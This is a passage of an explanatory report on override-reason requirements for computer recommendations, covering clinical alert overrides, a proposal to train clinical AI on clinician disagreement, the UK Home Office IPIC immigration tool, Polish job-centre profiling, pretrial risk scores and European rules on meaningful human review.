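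The evidence is strongest for irrelevant alerts, though most of it concerns overrides rather than reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75%. One reminded doctors to check a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished listing them. Removing irrelevant alerts probably also explains much of the lower override rate in Boston. But it didn't make the reasons reliable, since the clinicians there who overrode alerts heavily still broke most of their promises to monitor patients.

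At the veterans' hospitals, more than half of the required reasons were blank, even though a pharmacist received them with each prescription. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen the alert as an aid meant only for them, or assumed that the pharmacist could look in the patient's record. Doctors also faced few consequences for leaving the box blank. These data can't show whether having pharmacists question weak reasons would help.

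Repetition is the hardest cause to isolate. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) covers 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The override rate rose over the decade, reaching 89.7% in 2013. Doctors may have grown used to the alerts, but the patients and their recorded allergies may also have changed. More than a third of the recorded reactions were side effects, such as an upset stomach, rather than true allergies. The study also didn't measure whether doctors' reasons got worse.

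Doctors may explain themselves more when alerts are rarer and better targeted. They typed 98 comments across 742 overrides of the kidney disease alert, a rate of about 13%, compared with 0.3% in Riyadh. Many comments were specific, though one was just "x". In "angioedema to ACE!", for example, a doctor reported a dangerous swelling caused by the type of drug the alert recommended. The kidney disease alert was both rarer and better targeted than those in Riyadh, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

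To separate the effect of repetition from the other causes, researchers would need to follow the same doctors from their first alert while the rules and readers stayed the same. They could check whether doctors' fiftieth reasons matched patients' records as often as their first. Time may not be the whole explanation, since some students in Tao and colleagues' study repeated a stock phrase within their first eight reasons.

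### Complaints that expose faulty alerts

Even if most reasons are useless, a few can be valuable. The study by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), *Cranky comments*, began when a student happened to notice that doctors were using the reason box to complain. The researchers examined general advisory rules at a Boston health system, such as reminders to order a test. Of the 282 rules that had produced an alert, 120 had at least ten typed comments. The researchers read a sample of these comments, checked the patients' records, and found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved, together more than a quarter of the 282.

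One alert recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking them. Doctors replied "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The rule missed carvedilol, a beta blocker, because the software listed it under a different class. Another alert warned of low potassium in patients whose potassium was normal. It appeared whenever the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, for example because a blood sample was damaged. After the hospital fixed the rule, these alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

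The researchers called a rule broken if they found even one alert that contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 rules may have worked well most of the time. Still, a hospital can learn what to fix from a single good comment, but not from thousands of clicks on "not clinically significant".

Annoyed comments were a better sign of a faulty rule than frequent comments. When the researchers ranked the rules by how often their comments contained words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected in a random selection. When they ranked the rules by how often people commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty.

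The health system now sends all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. At one of the two institutions, a comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led the team to another rule that had missed carvedilol. Correcting that rule reduced the alert by 97%. The teams also try to tell people how they handled their feedback, which gives clinicians a reason to write useful comments. The study didn't test whether this improved the comments.

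Reading every comment takes time, since clinicians at Vanderbilt alone wrote 85,886 in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had the language model GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts. Five experts, who didn't know who had written each summary, rated the model's summaries as more complete than those of two physicians and about as accurate. The researchers first had to remove blank and single-character comments and entries such as "n/a" and "ok", and they also removed apparent passwords.

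### Training clinical AI on overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems learn directly from overrides by treating each one as a comparison between the treatment the AI recommended and the one the clinician chose. Developers already train chatbots on similar comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. The researchers, who work at a company called Altitude, developed the method while using clinical AI with patients but have not yet published a test of it.

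They distinguish five causes of an override, because each calls for a different correction:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The clinician has the same information but disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

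Suppose an AI system correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians override it because they have never started a patient on that drug. A simple training method would learn that the recommendation was bad and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in that area. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers their own choice to the recommendation is:

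σ(*β* × [value of the clinician's choice − value of the recommendation])

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and *β* increases with the clinician's skill. If the clinician's choice is better by one unit, the chance that the clinician prefers it is 62% with a *β* of 0.5 and 95% with a *β* of 3. The system therefore learns more from skilled clinicians' decisions. If the weights worked like votes, and the other 15 clinicians all accepted the drug, each of the 15 would need to count more than 2⅓ times as much as each of the 35 to correct the error.

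The weakness is that the system also has to work out how skilled each clinician is, partly by checking how well its current estimate of the best treatment predicts their decisions. An excellent doctor who often disagrees with the system when it is wrong could therefore look unskilled and lose influence over it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and would check the trained system against patient outcomes. That check is also difficult, because doctors may override more often for patients who are already sicker.

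The proposed system infers the cause of an override from patterns of behaviour, without using stated reasons. Rote reasons therefore wouldn't mislead it directly, but unthinking decisions would. Singh and colleagues note that someone who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking gives the system almost no information. The same is true of a doctor who overrides nearly every alert without reading it.

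Developers could use the reasons doctors select from a menu to label the cause of each override, but rote justifications would make those labels unreliable. Suppose doctors override an alert 100 times. In 40 cases they think about their reason, choosing "not clinically significant" in 10 and "will monitor" in 30. In the other 60 they click whichever option comes first.

| First choice on the menu | "Not clinically significant" | "Will monitor" |
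|---|---|---|
| "Not clinically significant" | 70 | 30 |
| "Will monitor" | 10 | 90 |

A system trained on labels from the first menu would learn that the alert is usually pointless, while one trained on labels from the second would learn that the alert is usually right and that doctors respond by monitoring the patient. The doctors behaved identically in both cases, and only the order of the menu changed. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the careless clicks all favour the first choice and so don't cancel out.

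The first mistake could also be permanent. Singh and colleagues warn that once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the system gets no new evidence that stopping was wrong. They suggest occasionally testing these dropped recommendations.

Developers can delete nonsense such as "CCCC", as Liu and colleagues did, but they can't tell how much thought went into a plausible menu choice. Randomizing the menu order would at least show how many people click whichever item comes first. Developers could also check reasons against what the doctor did next, counting "will monitor" as a plan only if the doctor ordered the test. That rule would have excluded almost two-thirds of the monitoring promises that Slight and colleagues checked.

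## Officials and judges who must explain only a departure

Some public bodies also ask for a reason only when staff depart from a computer's recommendation. Britain has done this in immigration enforcement, Poland in its job centres and several American states in pretrial release decisions. These systems use fixed rules or scoring formulas, not AI. Mistakes by prescribing software affect patients, who can usually ask their doctor about a drug, whereas a person wrongly selected for deportation may never learn that a computer recommended it.

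### A Home Office tool that selects immigration cases

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It searches people's records for cases that meet certain conditions and recommends an enforcement action for officials to consider. Managers can filter the recommendations by age, nationality, location and other details, then assign them to teams.

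The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) sets out the steps for staff who prepare people's return to another country. Officials must check the person's record in the main case system before they accept a recommendation, reject it or place it on hold.

| | Accept | Reject | Place on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a reason from a list | No | Yes, one or more | Yes |
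| Write an explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time the case stays on its tab, where staff can change the decision | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |

An official who is unsure can therefore avoid writing an explanation only by accepting the recommendation. Doctors who saw the kidney disease alert could at least postpone it without giving a reason.

According to the manual, officials' explanations for rejecting recommendations help identify problems in the rules or the data. This is a sensible purpose, and complaints about faulty hospital alerts helped identify problems in the same way. It also explains why only rejections require an explanation, since an official who agrees with a recommendation has no fault to report. But an official who accepts a recommendation without checking it won't report a fault either, so the Home Office learns least about the mistakes its staff overlook.

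Accepting a recommendation takes two clicks on the screen, but nothing happens to the person until someone also enters the action in the main case system. Staff who reject a recommendation should update that system too, where applicable, so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. Accepting might take longer over the whole task, but the design clearly makes it easier at the moment of decision.

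### The criticism, the reply and the regulator

The campaign group Privacy International obtained IPIC documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) criticises the requirement to explain only rejections and the shorter period for changing an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations automatically when rejecting them takes more work.

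The Home Office gave its answer during a dispute over how much of the material it had to release. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, quotes the answer at length in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office said that IPIC applies rules and is not trained on data, and that a member of staff considers its recommendations. It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

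These answers address only some of the criticism. Officials with no target for acceptances could still be under pressure to clear a certain number of cases a week, which makes a quick option attractive. Human review is itself in dispute, because a person can open every case and still check very little, as Skitka's students did even with perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen.

The two sides also disagree about what accepting a recommendation means. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only recommends which case an official should progress next. If so, a wrong acceptance mostly wastes time, because other decisions follow. But in the same correspondence it said that accepting a recommendation means the immigration action is appropriate, and rejecting it means the action is not. That is a judgement about the person's case, and a colleague who later sees the acceptance could reasonably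 assume that someone has already made that judgement carefully.

In a November 2024 freedom of information ruling, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool and allowed the department to withhold the remaining material. The ICO did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations or whether the tool complies with data protection law.

Privacy International made a formal data protection complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises the complaint, which also covers a second tool, used to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The group describes two features as "design nudges": officials must explain only a departure from the recommendation, and they have less time to change an acceptance. It argues that these discourage proper scrutiny and so breach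 the legal duty to process personal data fairly. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law.

The headline of Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports an investigation, but the article describes only the complaint. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision since. IPIC still seems to be in use. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the Open Rights Group, lists it among the tools that the immigration system is testing or using.

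In its published summaries, Privacy International infers the effect of requiring reasons only for rejections from the system's design, and gives no acceptance rates. The Home Office could easily supply them, because managers can download a record of every decision, including who made it, and see the totals for each rule. It could also run a trial in which half of the teams explain acceptances as well as rejections for a few months. Experienced officials who didn't know which team had handled a case could then recheck a sample of accepted cases from each half. The acceptance rate alone would prove much less, as Poland's experience illustrates.

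### Polish job centres and the 0.58%

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff interviewed each person, the software scored the answers, and the total determined the person's profile and therefore what help they could get. People in the third profile, classed by the system as furthest from finding work, lost access to most ordinary support.

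Staff could change a profile they thought was wrong, but the software recorded the change and they had to type a justification. They could leave the computer's choice in place without explaining anything.

*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the digital rights group Panoptykon, reports that staff changed only 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Critics of automated government often cite this figure as proof that human oversight failed, and the requirement to justify changes seems an obvious cause.

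The justification box may have contributed to the low rate of changes, but the researchers found other causes. Staff had little time for each person, some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile, and many regarded the computer's result as more objective than their own opinion. Any of these could have kept the rate low without the box. But the fear of supervisors is hard to separate from the box, because a supervisor would look at a change recorded with a name and a reason.

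In Poland, the official count also misses some disagreement. Staff who knew how the interview worked could steer a person's answers, or alter them, until the software produced the profile they wanted. The records then showed no override, and staff had nothing to justify. The requirement may therefore have hidden some overrides instead of preventing them. Persell and colleagues found no sign of a similar workaround among doctors who saw the antibiotic prompt.

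The rate also doesn't show how many mistakes staff missed. If 10% of the profiles were wrong and every change corrected one, staff would have caught fewer than 6% of the wrong profiles. If only 0.6% were wrong, they could have caught nearly all of them. Nobody had an independent record of the right profile for each person, and there may not have been a single right answer, since the profile was partly a way of rationing help.

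The figure's main weakness is that it has no comparison. The system was national, so there was no similar group of job centres where staff could change profiles without typing anything. Doctors in Riyadh, whose work was very different, also had to select a reason, yet they overrode 95% of alerts. People who think a computer is usually wrong will override it thousands of times even if they have to give a reason. Those who trust it, or fear their managers, may rarely do so whether or not a reason is required.

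In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have used an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, to set out which personal data the profiling system could use. The government abolished profiling the following year, but not because of the system's low override rate.

### When correcting the computer takes extra work

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of effort from the effects of trust and fear of supervisors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggested labels for data. Unlike IPIC and the Polish system, this experiment concerns AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by a large international panel, cites it.

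The researchers randomly varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether people were paid for good performance, and whether someone who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to correct it. People who had to correct errors were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. They could avoid the extra work by deciding that the AI was right.

This is the effect that Privacy International fears, in a much less serious setting. It also fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people agreed with a decision aid more when they had to justify only their disagreements. But the annotators had to provide the right answer, not explain why they rejected the wrong one. Finding the right answer can be harder than typing "out of date", so a reason box might discourage fewer overrides. It might also discourage more, because a correction has an obvious use, whereas officials may suspect that nobody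 reads their explanations, and people may resent pointless work more than useful work.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and those who favoured automation accepted more of them. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so sceptical people may also have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern resembles the Polish case, where staff who saw the computer as objective had little reason to look for its mistakes. If attitudes matter this much, removing a one-sided requirement could leave most overreliance in place.

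### Judges who depart from a pretrial risk score

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial see a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new crime. New Jersey has used one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, statewide since 2017. It is a published formula, not a machine-learning system. It combines nine facts, such as the person's age, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, into two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violence. A separate chart turns these results into a recommendation, from release without conditions to no release.

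Under New Jersey's pretrial release statute (section 2A:162-23), if a judge's order on the method or conditions of release is contrary to the recommendation in the risk assessment, the judge must give an explanation in the document that authorises the release. A judge who follows the recommendation does not have to give one.

Detention, by contrast, requires an application from the prosecutor, and a judge who orders it must write down findings of fact and reasons, whatever the assessment recommended.

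| Judge's decision | Written reasons required by these rules |
|---|---|
| Release on the recommended conditions | No |
| Release on stricter or looser conditions | Yes |
| Release despite a recommendation against it | Yes |
| Detention, whether or not the assessment favoured it | Yes |

New Jersey's requirement is therefore one-sided only for conditions of release. Jailing someone is the decision that does the most harm if it is wrong, and judges must explain it in writing even when they agree with the computer. The gap is in the first row of the table. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone with an electronic tag doesn't have to explain why the tag was necessary, even though the person might have been safe without it.

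England and Wales have something close to a two-sided requirement, though it does not involve a risk score. Under the Bail Act 1976, courts must give reasons when they refuse bail, attach conditions to it, or grant it after the prosecutor has argued against it. In a contested case, the court must therefore explain its decision whether it grants or refuses bail.

Nobody has isolated the effect of New Jersey's explanation rule on judges' decisions. The state nearly abolished cash bail when it introduced the assessment, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from those of the other changes.

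A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk assessment classified as low or moderate risk, and judges who departed from the default were supposed to give a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first but drifted back towards their earlier habits over the following years. The number of people released rose only slightly. An experienced judge can cite a reason such as "flight risk" without much thought, and whatever effect the duty to explain had, it wasn't enough to keep judges following the recommendation.

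### Standard phrases in bail decisions

Courts have required written reasons for detention for much longer than they have used risk scores, so there is plenty of evidence about what judges write, much of it discouraging. Fair Trials (2016), in *A Measure of Last Resort?*, examined pretrial detention in ten European Union countries and found that judges' reasons were often formulaic, using standard wording instead of discussing the person's circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights has made the same complaint for decades. In *Smirnova v. Russia* (2003), it repeated that arguments for and against release must not be "general and abstract", and it has since ruled against Russia in many cases where courts extended detention with stock phrases.

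A phrase such as "may abscond" is as vague as a doctor's "benefits outweigh risk". It gives the detained person nothing specific to dispute, though the decision may still have been right.

Unlike most prescribers, bail judges know that a higher court may read what they write. Accountability to a competent reader who can reverse a decision is close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommended, yet the stock phrases persisted. One likely reason is that most detained people never take their case to a higher court. Another is that a phrase that has survived one appeal becomes the safe thing to write in the next case, so judges can learn from review which words to use without thinking harder about the facts.

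The number of decisions also affects what kind of explanation is practical. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), a federal appeals court considered bail hearings for minor offences in and around Houston. It required the officials who set bail to state specific reasons for each decision, but refused to require those reasons in writing, because that would have meant about 50,000 written opinions a year. The court evidently thought spoken reasons were more realistic. Officials required to write their reasons might also have repeated the same paragraph from case to case.

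### The case for asking only about departures

The best argument for a one-sided rule is that it makes decisions more consistent. Two defendants with the same record should not get different treatment because they came before different judges. If both get the same recommendation, a judge who wants to treat one differently has to say what sets that defendant apart. Judges can still depart in unusual cases, but it is harder for them to do so on a whim.

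Appeals provide a second argument for requiring judges to explain departures. A higher court can compare a decision that follows a published recommendation with the recommendation, but it can't tell whether a departure was sensible unless the judge explains it. American federal sentencing works largely on this principle. Judges must give some reason for every sentence, but they must state specific reasons in writing when they go outside the range in the official guidelines. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court added that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Requiring some explanation for every sentence and more for departures may suit busy courts better than requiring explanations only for departures or equally detailed ones for every sentence.

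Requiring explanations only for departures also saves time. Officials who agree with 95 out of 100 recommendations write five explanations instead of 100, which is few enough that a supervisor might read them.

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the recommendation deserves to be the starting point. A public commission writes the federal sentencing guidelines, anyone can read them, and lawyers argue about them in court. The Home Office has kept many details of IPIC's rules secret because it fears that people would use them to avoid enforcement. The rules may be good, but the people they affect can't check them. Before making such a system's recommendations the default in every case, an agency should at least know how often they are wrong and whether most overrides are mistakes, since the break-even calculation for forecasters depends on both.

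The argument about appeals is also incomplete, because a one-sided rule creates a record only when someone departs from the recommendation. A person harmed by a wrong acceptance gets no explanation to challenge. In New Jersey, that person at least has a lawyer and a published formula, but someone selected by IPIC may not know the tool exists.

Recommendations also affect how much blame an official faces for a mistake, even without a justification requirement. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation gave them cover, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the system advised it. Requiring an explanation only for departures strengthens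 that protection, because only judges who disagree must sign a statement that a newspaper could later quote.

In Kentucky, this cover favoured release, but in immigration enforcement it would favour action against the person, because IPIC recommends people for enforcement. Whether or not officials disagree with the recommendation, agencies could require a reason whenever a decision takes something important away from a person, as New Jersey does with detention. Officials would then have to explain accepting a recommended return. They would probably develop stock phrases, but a lawyer or auditor could at least check each one against the file.

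### What the law requires of human reviewers

European and British law give people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone, so the quality of human review is a legal question. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, generally bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but the organisation must then usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

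A decision may still fall under this rule when a person clicks Accept. European regulators' guidance on Article 22 requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the SCHUFA case (2023), about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By that reasoning, a very low override rate could be evidence against an organisation, though the Polish figures show why a court should ask what caused it.

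Neither the article nor the ruling requires the reviewer to write down a reason for agreeing or disagreeing. Other laws may require a reason for the final decision, but that is separate. For example, the Home Office can explain in a letter to a migrant why it intends to remove them, without mentioning that IPIC selected the case or why the official accepted the selection.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make more of these decisions, though the limits are tighter where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them object, obtain human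 intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

The ICO published that draft guidance for comment on 31 March 2026. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group that responded to it, notes that the guidance is also meant to clear up common confusion about automated decisions. The part on what counts as meaningful involvement matters most for a tool like IPIC. The ICO warned in its earlier guidance on AI and data protection that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. If reviewers must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, the organisation has written evidence of thought for every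 rejection but none for the acceptances, which are the decisions it would need to defend.

The duty to process personal data fairly applies whether or not a human takes part. The ICO could therefore accept Privacy International's fairness argument and find the "design nudges" unfair even if it decided that officials' involvement was meaningful. It could also decide that a short text box is ordinary administration.

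Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

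The Act doesn't require reviewers to record why they accepted or overrode a recommendation. It mentions automation bias but leaves the remedy to designers and employers, who could comply by running a training course. An organisation that has to explain a decision under Article 86 would find recorded reasons useful, so that article may do more to spread justification boxes than the article on oversight.

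The Act also excludes many of the systems in this section, even though officials using them would face the same temptation to click Accept. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A tool like IPIC would therefore probably fall outside it even in an EU country, and Poland's points system might have too.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include assessing whether a person is creditworthy and many uses in border control, public benefits and the courts. A European bank that gives its loan officers AI recommendations about individual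 applicants will therefore have to provide for human oversight from December 2027, but it can still decide whether the officers must explain an override, an acceptance, both or neither.
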